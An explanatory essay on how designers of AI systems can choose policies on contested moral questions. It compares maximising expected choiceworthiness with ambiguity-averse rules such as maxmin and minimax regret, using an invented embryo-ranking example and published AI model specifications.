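# Ambiguity-averse decision rules for choosing an AI system's policy on contested moral questions

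## What a designer has to decide, and why probabilities may be missing

Ambiguity-averse decision rules are methods for choosing when nobody can defend precise probabilities for the relevant possibilities. Economists and statisticians developed most of them for uncertainty about facts, such as the yield of an investment. They may also help designers of AI systems, who have to decide how a system acts on questions where people disagree about right and wrong. A designer faces several moral views, meaning theories or positions that rank or score the available options. The designer also has some credence in each view, meaning a degree of confidence, from 0 to 1, that the view is correct, but these credences may be little better than guesses.

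Suppose a couple in fertility treatment have five embryos and a laboratory report that gives each embryo several polygenic scores, which estimate disease risk or some other trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. The couple upload the report to an AI assistant and ask which embryo to transfer first. Choosing an embryo this way is legal where they live. The assistant could rank the embryos on every trait in the report, or only for serious disease and not for height or predicted schooling. It could also explain the scores and the arguments about using them and leave the ranking to the couple, or it could decline to help.

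People disagree about which response is right, partly because some understand the genetics better, but also because their moral views differ. Some hold that reproductive choices belong to the parents and that an adviser who withholds lawful help wrongs them. Others hold that parents ought to choose the child with the best prospects, so a full ranking helps them do their duty. Some disability advocates object that such selection expresses contempt for people who live with the conditions being selected against. Anyone who gives an embryo the moral standing of a person will think it wrong to choose which embryos to discard, whatever the trait.

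The designer picks a moral policy, a general rule for how the system acts across all cases of one contested kind, not just for this couple. An assistant's policy reaches everyone who asks, and any mistake in it recurs each time, whereas a doctor with eccentric opinions about embryo selection affects only their own patients, who can go elsewhere. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, the public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) compared its models to any system that deals with hundreds of millions of users. The couples among those users did not choose the policy, and neither did the children who will be born or the disabled people whose standing is at issue.

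Making the assistant neutral would not solve the designer's problem. Venugopal (2026), in *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models*, argues that when a question leaves several answers open, a model can give a definite one only by bringing in a criterion that the question did not contain. For example, if one student has higher grades and another has greater financial need, these facts don't settle who should get a scholarship until someone decides how much each counts. The paper defines correctness and neutrality so strictly that this claim is nearly true by definition, but it still applies to the couple's question. Venugopal suggests a conditional answer, such as one embryo if disease risk matters most and another if something else does. This works well as advice, but it is not neutral between the moral views, because the defender of parental choice recommends letting the couple supply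 the criterion and the opponent of selection rejects it. A conditional answer also doesn't help when the system has to act, for instance by removing a post or placing patients in a queue.

### Uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about morals

Some of the designer's uncertainty is factual. The designer may not know how well the scores predict disease, whether a score built on one population holds for another, or whether widespread selection would reduce public support for disabled people. Research can reduce this uncertainty. But a designer who knew all the answers could still have moral uncertainty about whether parents have a duty to choose the child with the best prospects, or whether an embryo has the standing of a person.

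The standard way to handle factual uncertainty is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* introduces this approach with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a physician, has a patient with a minor skin complaint and three drugs. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. If a full cure has a utility of 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, and B and C are equally likely to be the cure, then B and C each have an expected utility of 0, while A has 90. Jill ought to prescribe A, even though she knows that one of the other drugs would do better.

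Drug A is the right prescription even though it has no chance of being the best, which counts against the rule of doing whatever is most likely to be the best act. Something similar may hold when the uncertainty is moral. Ranking embryos for serious disease only might be nobody's favourite policy but still a sensible choice for a designer who cannot tell which moral view is correct, because it is not as seriously wrong under any view as the alternatives are under some.

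To carry the calculation over, the designer needs a number for how strongly each moral view's reasons favour each option, called the option's choiceworthiness on that view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the word in much the same sense, for the strength of the reasons to choose an outcome, and notes that these reasons need not concern consequences. It also says that it is unclear how, if at all, expected utility theory extends to uncertainty about morality itself. The difficulty lies partly in the numbers for choiceworthiness and partly in the probabilities, which are given in Jackson's case.

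### Risk, ambiguity and Ellsberg's urn

Decision theorists distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, from ambiguity, where no single probability can be defended. A roulette wheel involves risk. The standard illustration of ambiguity is an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. A player chooses between bets A and B on the draw of one ball, then separately between bets C and D.

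| Bet | Pays $100 if the ball is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | red | 1/3 |
| B | black | somewhere from 0 to 2/3 |
| C | red or yellow | somewhere from 1/3 to 1 |
| D | black or yellow | 2/3 |

Most people prefer A to B and D to C. Each preference seems reasonable on its own, but no probability *b* of drawing a black ball fits both. A player who maximises expected utility and prefers A to B must think black less likely than red, so *b* is below 1/3. Bet C loses only on black, so its chance of winning is 1 − *b*. D's chance of winning is 2/3, so preferring D to C means that 2/3 is greater than 1 − *b*, which puts *b* above 1/3.

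Ordinary dislike of risk does not explain the pattern, because every bet has the same two outcomes, $100 or nothing, and the contradiction remains however much the player values the money. A and D both have known chances of winning. People who choose them show ambiguity aversion, a preference for options whose prospects depend less on unknown probabilities.

In doing so they violate the sure-thing principle, one of the axioms behind expected utility theory. Roughly, if one option is better whether or not some event occurs, and the chooser cannot influence the event, then that option is better overall. If the ball is yellow, A and B both pay nothing and C and D both pay $100, so neither choice matters. If the ball is not yellow, A and C pay on red and B and D pay on black, so choosing between A and B is the same as choosing between C and D. Someone who takes A over B should therefore take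 C over D.

The usual pattern may be wise or mistaken. Some players may suspect a trick and assume that the urn holds few balls of whichever colour they need to win. The psychologists Craig Fox and Amos Tversky reported in 1995 that the aversion appears when people can compare a vague bet with a clear one, but not when they judge the vague bet by itself. A preference that depends so much on presentation is weak evidence of how anyone ought to choose, which is what a designer needs to know. The urn does show that expected utility theory, with a single probability for each event, cannot represent an attitude that many thoughtful people have and can explain.

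### Why credences in moral views may be ambiguous

The player at Ellsberg's urn knows that it holds between 0 and 60 black balls, and somebody could count them. A designer who wants a credence for the view that embryo selection wrongs disabled people has much less information.

People usually defend a probability by pointing to a track record or a base rate. A weather forecaster can count how many of the days with a 70 per cent forecast of rain were wet. An insurer can start from the share of similar houses that burned down last year. Moral views have neither kind of support, because no later event reveals which view was correct, and there is no agreed set of settled moral questions from which to work out how often views of a given type turn out true. A survey of philosophers would measure how many accept a view, not how likely it is to be right. Philosophers also disagree about what counts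 as evidence. Some treat a strong intuition about a case as data for a moral theory, while others attribute the same intuition to upbringing. It is also open to dispute whether moral disagreement is evidence about a truth at all, or a conflict to settle fairly.

So a designer may be able to say only that the credence lies between, for example, 0.1 and 0.4. This credence range is the set of credences the designer cannot rule out. Using a range here extends Ellsberg's case rather than applies it, because there is a fact about what an urn contains, whereas some philosophers deny that there are moral facts to be uncertain about.

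A defender of ordinary expected utility will reply that a careful person can always name a best guess, and that whatever the designer chooses will fit some credences and not others. Suppose one view favours parental choice, another opposes selection, and their scores share a common scale. Declining to rank the embryos scores 0 on both views, while ranking them scores 10 on the first and −30 on the second. The weighted average then favours ranking if the credence in the opposing view is below 0.25, and declining if it is above. A designer who ranks the embryos is therefore behaving like someone with a credence below 0.25, whether or not they admit to having one. The defender concludes that the designer might as well think hard, write down a credence such as 0.2, and proceed.

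A range of probabilities also needs endpoints, and a designer who cannot defend 0.2 may have as much trouble defending 0.1 and 0.4. But being able to name a single probability does not mean there is evidence for it. In Ellsberg's two-urn example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Most people are indifferent between betting on red and betting on black in either urn, as if each colour had a probability of one half, yet they would rather bet on the first urn. The best guess is one half for both urns, but there is more information behind it for the first.

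The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes what a person ought to do given their beliefs from what they ought to do given their evidence. If beliefs are the standard, the best-guess reply is strong, since people can usually report how confident they feel. If evidence is the standard, the reply is weaker, because the evidence may not support one particular figure. A designer who has to justify a policy to millions of strangers is closer to the second situation, because saying they felt about 20 per cent sure would do little to justify the policy to someone who had read the same books and felt 40 per cent sure.

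The dispute does not matter in every case. If the designer's range in the invented example ran from 0.02 to 0.1, every credence in it would favour ranking the embryos, so a best guess would do no harm. With a range from 0.1 to 0.4, the answer depends on which credence the designer uses, so the designer needs either a defensible number or a rule that works without one.

### Contested moral questions in developers' documents

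AI companies already have to write guidance for such cases. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) acknowledged that models often work where "there is no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree", and that greater intelligence will not by itself settle which trade-offs to make. Its main response is a chain of command, which determines whose instructions prevail when those of OpenAI, developers and users conflict. The company reasoned that training models to decide which instructions to obey by OpenAI's own view of what is good for society would mean passing judgment on morality at a very broad level. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and starting the reply with ethical questions counts as a violation. By the same reasoning, the couple with the embryos would probably get their ranking.

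A chain of command settles who decides once somebody has given an instruction, but not how OpenAI should choose the defaults that apply when nobody has. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI told the model to present laws, norms and cultural perspectives on moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal without taking a stance, but to state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. If two of the highest-level principles conflicted, the model was to default to inaction. This cautious tie-breaker assumes that doing nothing is safe, yet OpenAI remarks in the same edition that refusing to discuss a polarising topic "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative".

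OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, publishing a new edition on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the document had been reorganised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Objectivity remains a strong default, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that wish from what it thinks they want to hear. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported that most rules are still defaults of this kind, with firm limits only where people need protection.

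The five values often conflict, as the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. Mowshowitz found the new edition similar in philosophy to the old one and complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so neither a model nor a reader learns from them what to do in a hard case. The passages Mowshowitz quotes do give some direction, though. The model may raise considerations that a user would care about on reflection, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. The model could therefore mention the disability objection to the couple, but it could not refuse on the ground that they would come to regret their choice.

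Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took a different course in January 2026. *'I Don't Think Morality Is Objective'* (Sibarium 2026), an article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, describes an 84-page constitution that Anthropic uses in training to instil good judgment and ethical character rather than a fixed list of rules and decision procedures. Mowshowitz similarly contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on virtue.

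According to these descriptions, neither company uses a formal decision rule for contested moral questions. OpenAI calls its guidance for grey areas "decision rubrics", lists of considerations to balance "without pretending there is a single mechanical rule", while Anthropic relies on the trained model's judgment. Both approaches are flexible, but an outsider cannot easily tell how much weight the objections to embryo selection received, or whether a different weight would have changed the policy.

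### Four rules

A designer who wants the weighing to be explicit can adapt a rule from the theory of choice under factual uncertainty. Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) means choosing the policy with the highest average choiceworthiness across the moral views, weighted by the designer's credence in each view. Maxmin means choosing the policy with the best worst case, where the worst case is either the least favourable moral view or the least favourable credence in the range. Minimax regret means choosing the policy whose largest possible shortfall, compared with the best policy available, is smallest. The smooth ambiguity rule averages over all the credences the designer considers possible, with an extra penalty for low expected scores whose severity the designer chooses.

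## Setting up the decision: options, moral views, credences and scales

To apply any of the four rules, a designer needs a list of options, a list of moral views and a score for each option under each view. Most versions of the rules also need credences, and what these measure depends on what kind of problem moral disagreement is.

Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, compares moral disagreement with two kinds that are easier to handle. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, an AI system advising them would treat their opinions as evidence about whether it is open. If Carla wants a skiing holiday and Dan wants to go snorkelling, neither is mistaken, so the system would look for a fair arrangement. But suppose Emma thinks that she and Fred ought to give their holiday money to charity, and Fred thinks they have no such obligation. It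 is not obvious whether the system should treat their opinions as evidence or look for a compromise.

Robinson sorts the proposals for AI systems into three kinds. Moral solutions apply a moral theory, or principles such as human rights, and give little weight to what people believe. Compromise solutions apply a fair procedure, such as a vote, to people's opinions. Epistemic solutions treat those opinions as evidence about which moral view is true and act on that evidence, for instance by using MEC. Robinson considers moral solutions the weakest, because a designer who picks one theory has taken a side, and principles that everyone accepts tend not to settle the hard cases. Robinson finds neither compromise nor epistemic solutions better in general, though if there are no moral facts, compromise may be the only approach that makes sense.

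The choice affects what it means to give a credence of 0.3 to the view that embryo selection is wrong. On the epistemic reading, 0.3 is the designer's confidence that the view is true, which could be reasonable whether few or most people agree with the view. On the compromise reading, 0.3 is the view's weight in a collective decision, most naturally the share of affected people who hold it. A range of credences on the epistemic reading reflects thin evidence about a moral question, and an opinion poll won't remove that uncertainty. On the compromise reading, the range reflects doubt about what people think or whose opinions should count, and a better poll could at least settle what they think. The arithmetic is the same on both readings, but strictly speaking the number is a credence only on the epistemic one.

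Robinson proposes choosing between the approaches by moral risk, meaning the chance of a moral mistake and how much would be lost by making it. Every design requires some contentious choices, which Robinson calls "morally risky design choices". For example, a vote based on what people buy on Amazon may be riskier than a careful synthesis of philosophers' views on free healthcare, but better data could reverse that ranking. This advice is useful for checking each step of a design, but it doesn't settle which decision rule to use. Minimising moral risk could mean minimising the average loss or the worst one, and MEC and the maxmin rules disagree about which to minimise.

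### Listing the options and the moral views

The options should exclude one another and together cover everything the system could do. A list of only helping and refusing omits partial help and referring the couple to a genetic counsellor. Partial help belongs on the list even if no moral view ranks it first, because such an option can still be the best choice under uncertainty, as drug A is in Jackson's example. Deferring to a person needs scores like any other option, because the counsellor has moral views too and some couples cannot afford one. Refusing with an explanation and pretending that the report is unreadable are separate options, because the pretence is dishonest.

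Adding an option can change how people judge the others. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, imagine a self-driving car in a tunnel that can avoid killing three pedestrians only by crashing into the wall, which would probably kill its passenger. People might judge that it should crash. But if the car could instead scrape along the wall, perhaps injuring the passenger and seriously injuring one pedestrian, crashing starts to seem like more than morality requires. So the designer should list all the options before scoring any of them.

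The moral views need not be complete ethical theories. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020), the main book on the subject, allows a "theory" to be a single consideration, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die. But credences must add up to 1, so the views must not overlap. Someone can believe both that parents have a right to choose and that choosing expresses contempt for disabled people, so the designer should list that combination separately from either belief alone.

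How many views to include matters more for some rules than for others. Under MEC, a far-fetched view with a tiny credence usually makes little difference, unless the stakes are enormous on that view. Worst-view maximin ignores credences, so any view on the list can determine the outcome. A designer using that rule therefore needs a reason for including or leaving out each view.

### Where a credence range could come from

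Surveys are the most obvious source. Robinson describes how Freedman and colleagues used one for kidney exchanges, where an algorithm matches donors with patients. The researchers asked people which characteristics should give a patient priority, combined the answers into a weight for each type of patient, and used the weights to improve the matching. Surveys in several countries, or with several wordings, would give a range rather than one figure. On the compromise reading, that is close to what the designer wants.

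On the epistemic reading, using survey results requires a further argument that popular opinion is a good guide to which moral views are correct. Robinson doubts that large groups judge better than individuals in ethics, as they sometimes do elsewhere. If finding the right moral theory resembles finding the right theory of physics, a popular vote would produce a "folk morality" about as accurate as folk physics.

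A panel of ethicists, clinicians and lawyers could give better-informed estimates, and the spread of their answers could serve as the range, though it would probably be too narrow. MacAskill and colleagues cite psychological research in which people who said they were 98 per cent certain were wrong about 30 per cent of the time, and most experts were as overconfident as laypeople. Those studies used questions with checkable answers, which moral questions lack, but there is little reason to expect people to be less overconfident about ethics.

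A designer could also ask the groups with most at stake, such as patients, clinics and disability organisations, which policies they could accept. This suits a designer who wants a compromise, but it is hard to infer credences in moral views from the answers. The groups are judging policies, not moral views, and may accept a policy because they expect something worse.

All these methods leave room for manipulation. The result depends on whom the designer asks and how the answers are combined. Robinson quotes a warning from the researcher Seth Baum that society has no single aggregate ethical view, and that different methods produce different views, some of them possibly catastrophic. Respondents can also exaggerate. MacAskill and colleagues point out that tactical voting is a problem for people's stated preferences but not for moral theories, because only people can misreport their rankings.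 The problem returns when a designer gets the numbers from people. A campaign group could tell its members to report complete certainty, and under a cautious rule it may need to shift only one end of the range.

Designers' own interests can also affect the range. A company that wants its assistant to help could set the top of the range at 0.2 and describe the result as cautious. Asking a language model for the range would not make it neutral, because such models' moral judgements are unstable. It would help if the designer chose the method for setting the range before working out which policy it leads to, published the method, and reported how far each endpoint could move before the policy changed.

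### An illustration

This example uses invented numbers and assumes that only two moral views matter to the couple's request. The permissive view favours parental choice. On the restrictive view, selecting for traits such as height is strongly objectionable, and selecting against serious disease is only mildly so. "Help" means ranking the embryos on every trait in the report, "Qualified help" means ranking them for serious disease only, and "Decline" means not ranking them. The designer's credence in the restrictive view lies between 0.1 and 0.5, with a best guess of 0.3, and the remaining credence goes to the permissive view.

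| Option | Permissive view | Restrictive view | Restrictive view, plus 100 | Restrictive view, times 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 10 | −10 | 90 | −50 |
| Qualified help | 4 | −1 | 99 | −5 |
| Decline | 0 | 2 | 102 | 10 |

The last two columns rewrite the restrictive view on different scales without changing its content, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does not change the temperature. In all three versions, Decline comes first, and the gap between Help and Qualified help is three times the gap between Qualified help and Decline. Many moral theories determine only the ranking of the options and the ratios between such gaps. MacAskill and colleagues explain that when a theory's ranking, including its ranking of gambles, satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility, its scores are determined only up to a positive affine transformation. Multiplying all the scores by a positive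 number, or adding the same number to each, therefore does not misrepresent the theory.

Adding the same number to all of one view's scores can change which option a decision rule chooses. On the original scores, worst-view maximin chooses Decline, because its lowest score is 0, compared with −1 for Qualified help and −10 for Help. Once 100 is added to every restrictive score, each option's lowest score comes from the permissive view, and the rule chooses Help, whose lowest score is 10. The addition does not affect MEC, because at a credence of 0.3 every option gains 30 points, or minimax regret, because the gaps between the best restrictive score and the others stay the same.

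Multiplying the restrictive scores by 5 does change MEC's choice, from Help to Decline. At the best guess of 0.3, expected choiceworthiness falls from 4 to −8 for Help and from 2.5 to 1.3 for Qualified help, and rises from 0.6 to 3 for Decline. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, calls this the Scale Problem and says that advice that depends on an arbitrary choice of scale is "no recommendation at all".

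To avoid such reversals, the designer has to justify comparisons between the two views. A level comparison is a claim that an option scores higher on one view than the same or a different option scores on the other. A unit comparison is a claim that the difference in score between two options on one view is larger than the difference between the same or a different pair on the other.

| Rule | Needs level comparisons | Needs unit comparisons |
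|---|---|---|
| MEC | no | yes |
| Worst-view maximin | yes | no |
| Maxmin over the credence range | yes | yes |
| Minimax regret | no | yes |
| Smooth ambiguity rule | yes | yes |

Maxmin over the credence range needs both unit and level comparisons between moral views because it averages the scores at each credence and then finds the credence with the lowest average. Adding 100 to the restrictive view's scores raises each average by 50 at a credence of 0.5 in that view but by only 10 at a credence of 0.1, so it can change which credence is the worst case. The smooth rule also compares averages at different credences, so it needs both kinds of comparison too. *Moral Uncertainty* leaves level comparisons aside, so it is less useful to a designer who wants a maxmin rule than to one who wants MEC.

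### Putting the scores on a common scale

One way to find a shared unit is to look for a case on which the views agree. Both views in the example might consider misreporting a disease score to the couple wrong to the same degree. The designer could then use the wrongness of that act as the unit for measuring everything else.

Agreement of this kind may not give two moral views a shared unit. Utilitarians count every gain in wellbeing equally, while prioritarians give more weight to gains for people who are worse off. Both think that saving two people in identical circumstances is twice as good as saving one. MacAskill and colleagues consider a drug that would give two people nine more years each. Under a square-root formula for prioritarianism, saving the second person is worth 9 utilitarian units and 1 prioritarian unit if both people are 16. If both are 64, it is still worth 9 utilitarian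 units but only about half a prioritarian unit. The exchange rate nearly doubles between the two cases, so there is no single rate to use.

Makins asks how much the decision-maker would want each option, supposing a given moral theory were true. This avoids comparing theories, because every score measures the strength of the same person's desires. It also works for moral codes that don't assign numerical values to options, such as the Ten Commandments. The philosopher Richard Bradley has objected that a supposition is a standpoint from which one evaluates things, so comparing desires across suppositions makes no sense. Makins replies that people do this easily, as when they want to go to the beach if it is sunny but not if it rains. Makins also allows desires to mix morality with self-interest. That may be reasonable for an individual's own choices, but at an AI company it would let commercial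 interests influence scores that determine how millions of other people are treated.

If no common scale exists, the designer can impose one by normalisation, which stretches or shrinks each view's scores until they match in some respect. Ted Lockhart proposed matching the range, so that each view's best available option counts as equally good and each view's worst as equally bad. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qualified help then scores 0.4 on the permissive view and 0.75 on the restrictive view. Multiplying the original restrictive scores by 5 doesn't change these numbers, because the rescaling cancels it.

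Andrew Sepielli objected that this is arbitrary, since one could just as well match the distance between each view's best option and its average one. Lockhart defended the method by comparing it to giving every voter one vote. MacAskill and colleagues accept the ideal of "equal say" for views that really have no common scale, but deny that matching ranges achieves it. They imagine Sophie, who has 99 per cent credence in a version of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is 10 billion people living in agony, and 1 per cent in an absolutist view that treats any lie as among the worst possible acts. If the ranges match across all possible decisions, one lie is as bad on the absolutist view as all that agony is on the utilitarian one. Sophie should therefore not lie to a murderer to save her family, even if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001 per cent.

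They propose matching the variance instead, which is the average squared distance of a view's scores from their mean. An absolutist view puts nearly every act at one extreme or the other, so matching variances shrinks its range and reduces its influence. They also argue more generally that a view has no influence on the choice if it scores all options the same, and that the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) measures how far a view is from doing so. Their second general argument is that, starting from complete uncertainty about the credences, matching variances ensures that a tiny increase in the credence of any view does the same amount of good by that view's own standard.

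This formula is better motivated, but the result still depends on which options the designer counts. Dividing one option into two trivially different versions changes the variance. MacAskill and colleagues fix this by giving each option a size, which the two versions then share, though somebody has to choose the sizes. Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change the result. Suppose the designer adds a fourth option to the example, urging the couple to select for height and intelligence, which scores 8 on the permissive view and −40 on the restrictive one. Help scores higher on both views, but the new option widens the restrictive view's range from 12 points to 42, so that view's objection to Help counts for less after normalisation. At a credence of 0.5, MEC with either kind of normalisation then moves from Qualified help to Help. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively accept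 this kind of dependence because nobody can survey every conceivable option. A designer should at least leave out options that no one is seriously considering.

Normalisation is also less useful for the maxmin rules than for MEC. The argument for giving each view equal say concerns units, and gives no reason to think that the worst option on one view is exactly as bad as the worst on another. Rescaling every view to run from 0 to 1 nevertheless treats those options as equally bad.

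### Scores without exact values

In *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, Carr suggests that some of these numbers may have no exact value. An option can have imprecise choiceworthiness, which means its score is a range rather than a single number. Carr compares this to the latitude of Chile, which is accurately given as a range from 17 to 56 degrees south. Unlike a credence range, this range does not express uncertainty, because there is no exact score to discover.

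The same approach works when each view has exact scores but the exchange rate between them is indeterminate, which is probably the more common problem for a designer. Suppose one restrictive unit is worth anything from 1 to 5 permissive units. At a credence of 0.3, Help has the highest expected choiceworthiness up to a rate of about 1.6, Qualified help from there to about 3.1, and Decline above that. A lenient rule that Carr discusses permits any option that is best at some rate in the range, so here it permits all three. Stricter rules, including a form of maxmin, would narrow the choice. Using a range is more honest than inventing an exchange rate, but the designer then needs a cautious rule even with an exact credence.

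Carr also points out that averaging two views with imprecise scores requires pairing particular scores from one with particular scores from the other. In Carr's example, one way of pairing them permits either of two acts and another permits only one, although the ranges are identical. Neither view seems to determine which pairing is right. Carr's preferred solution is to drop whole theories and assign credences directly to claims about the options, for instance that ranking embryos for height is acceptable, or that it is monstrous. Replying to an earlier version of this idea, Aboodi (2022) argues in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons* that the method still needs a justification for its value comparisons, though he also offers a way to make it usable. The objection seems right from a designer's standpoint, because someone still has to say how much worse "monstrous"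 is than "acceptable".

### Credences that change with the context

So far, each view has had the same credence for every option. Szabo and Modgil argue that this is a mistake when the credences come from surveys about simplified dilemmas. They treat a credence as the share of people who endorse a theory and think the system should adjust it to the situation. The system should give less weight to a theory that depends on predicting consequences when it has little time to compute them or when distant effects are very uncertain. It should also give less weight to a rule-based theory in situations the rules were not written for.

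Their example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. It can save either a store of insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right room. The survey gives a credence of 0.6 to act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, and 0.4 to two-level utilitarianism, which applies rules where they exist and otherwise calculates consequences. Under act utilitarianism, saving the insulin scores 1 and saving the patient scores 0. Under two-level utilitarianism, the scores are 4 and 3. Both theories therefore favour saving the insulin.

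The robot has very little computing power, so Szabo and Modgil multiply a theory's credence by 0.1 wherever its score for an option depends on calculating consequences, and then rescale the credences to add up to 1. For the insulin, both theories' scores depend on such calculations, so the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4. For the patient, two-level utilitarianism's score can come from a rule about saving lives, so its credence rises to about 0.87. The expected choiceworthiness is 2.2 for the insulin and 2.61 for the patient. Under MEC, the robot therefore goes to the patient, although both theories rank the insulin higher.

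This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires that if every view ranks one option above another, the overall ranking does so too. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of decision rules can violate the principle in the same way whenever the context can change the credences freely. They regard the violation as a variant of Simpson's paradox rather than a flaw. In the best-known example of the paradox, the University of California, Berkeley admitted women at a higher rate than men department by department but at a lower rate overall, because women had applied more often to selective departments.

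The comparison arguably counts against them. At Berkeley the overall figure was misleading, and the departmental figures better showed whether women were at a disadvantage. In the hospital case, the equivalent of the departmental figures is the theory-by-theory comparison, which favours the insulin both times. The result also depends on a level comparison that MEC does not normally need. Subtracting 3 from both of the two-level scores does not change that theory's preferences, but the insulin then wins by 1 to 0.

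The robot's poor predictions create uncertainty about facts, so they should be reflected in the scores, for example as a lower expected benefit from saving insulin that people may turn out not to need. A designer can still give a view different credences in different settings, such as a fertility clinic and a general-purpose chatbot. If the credences are the same for every option within one decision, MEC will always rank one option above another when all the views do.

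## Maximising expected choiceworthiness: the standard rule

Most research on moral uncertainty starts from MEC, and the cautious rules are easiest to understand as departures from it. For an option A, the credence-weighted average that MEC maximises is:

EC(A) = C₁ × CW₁(A) + C₂ × CW₂(A) + … + Cₙ × CWₙ(A)

C₁ is the credence in the first view, CW₁(A) is the score of option A on that view, and so on for all *n* views.

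In the embryo example, with a best-guess credence of 0.3, Help scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4. This is the highest score of the three options, so the assistant should rank the embryos on every trait in the report. The answer changes as the credence rises.

| Credence in the restrictive view | Help | Qualified help | Decline | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 3.5 | 0.2 | Help |
| 0.3 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.6 | Help |
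| 0.4 | 2 | 2 | 0.8 | Help or Qualified help |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | Qualified help |
| 0.6 | −2 | 1 | 1.2 | Decline |

MEC ranks Help first when the credence is below 0.4, Qualified help from 0.4 to about 0.57, and Decline above that. Decline never comes first within the designer's range of 0.1 to 0.5, so a designer who uses MEC can drop it without settling on a figure. The remaining question is whether the credence is above or below 0.4, which is easier to argue about than whether it is 0.27 or 0.31. Colleagues who would defend 0.15 and 0.35 can agree on Help, but MEC offers no way to settle a dispute between 0.35 and 0.45. The thresholds also depend on the assumption that the two views share a common scale.

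*Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023), which sets out MEC as a rule for an AI system choosing between actions, warns that a probability produced by a trained model is not itself a measure of choiceworthiness. A model can assign a 99 per cent probability to a white lie being wrong even if the lie is not very wrong.

### Following the most likely view instead

Philosophers often treated MEC as the default without arguing for it, as MacAskill and Ord (2020) remarked in *Why maximize expected choice-worthiness?* Their paper argues for MEC, beginning with the failings of two simpler rules.

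Under one of these, My Favourite Theory, the system follows whichever moral view has the highest credence. This rule needs no common scale, but its result depends on how the designer divides up the views. Suppose the restrictive view has credence 0.4 and the permissive view has 0.6. The system then chooses Help. If the designer splits the permissive view into two slightly different versions with credence 0.3 each, the restrictive view has the highest credence and the system chooses Decline, even though the total credence that helping is right is still 0.6.

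Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman tried to fix this by counting two theories as one only if the decision-maker is certain that they will never disagree in practice. MacAskill and colleagues reply that any real person's credence would then be spread very thinly across many theories. They imagine Tracy, who has 2 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, which differ only in rare cases. All 98 versions favour an equal distribution of some resource, yet under My Favourite Theory, Tracy should choose the unequal distribution that utilitarianism recommends.

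Gustafsson once defended My Favourite Theory but has since turned against it. *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* argues that the rule can prescribe a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory the person has any credence in. Gustafsson finds the same fault in variance normalisation, so a designer who uses it to put the scores on a common scale does not avoid the problem.

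My Favourite Option avoids the counting problem by choosing the option most likely to be permissible, whichever views permit it. Under this rule, Tracy would choose the equal distribution. But the rule doesn't account for how much is at stake. Suppose option A is permissible on a view with 51 per cent credence and gravely wrong on a view with 49 per cent, while option B is slightly wrong on the first view and permissible on the second. My Favourite Option selects A. MacAskill and colleagues think, plausibly, that risking a grave wrong for a 2-point advantage in credence is reckless.

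MacAskill (2014) gives a case in *Normative Uncertainty* where the best choice is one that no view ranks first. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and three patients with the same illness: a man and two chimpanzees. She thinks chimpanzees' welfare is equally likely to have no moral value or to matter as much as a human's.

| Option | Chimpanzees do not matter | Chimpanzees matter equally | Expected score |
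|---|---|---|---|
| Give it all to the man | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Split it between all three | 99 | 199 | 149 |
| Give it all to the chimpanzees | 0 | 200 | 100 |

Splitting the drug almost cures the man and half cures the chimpanzees. Susan knows that this is not the best option on either view, but both of the other options risk a serious wrong. My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option never recommend such a compromise when another option is more likely to be right, so they would usually rule out policies such as Qualified help. At every credence in the designer's range below 0.5, both rules would choose Help.

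### The parallel with factual uncertainty

These cases show that a good rule should weigh credences against stakes, but not that it should rank options by their average choiceworthiness, weighted by credence. To support averaging, MacAskill and colleagues argue that expected utility theory applies in the same way whether the uncertain facts concern biology, history or anything else, so it would be arbitrary to make an exception for moral claims.

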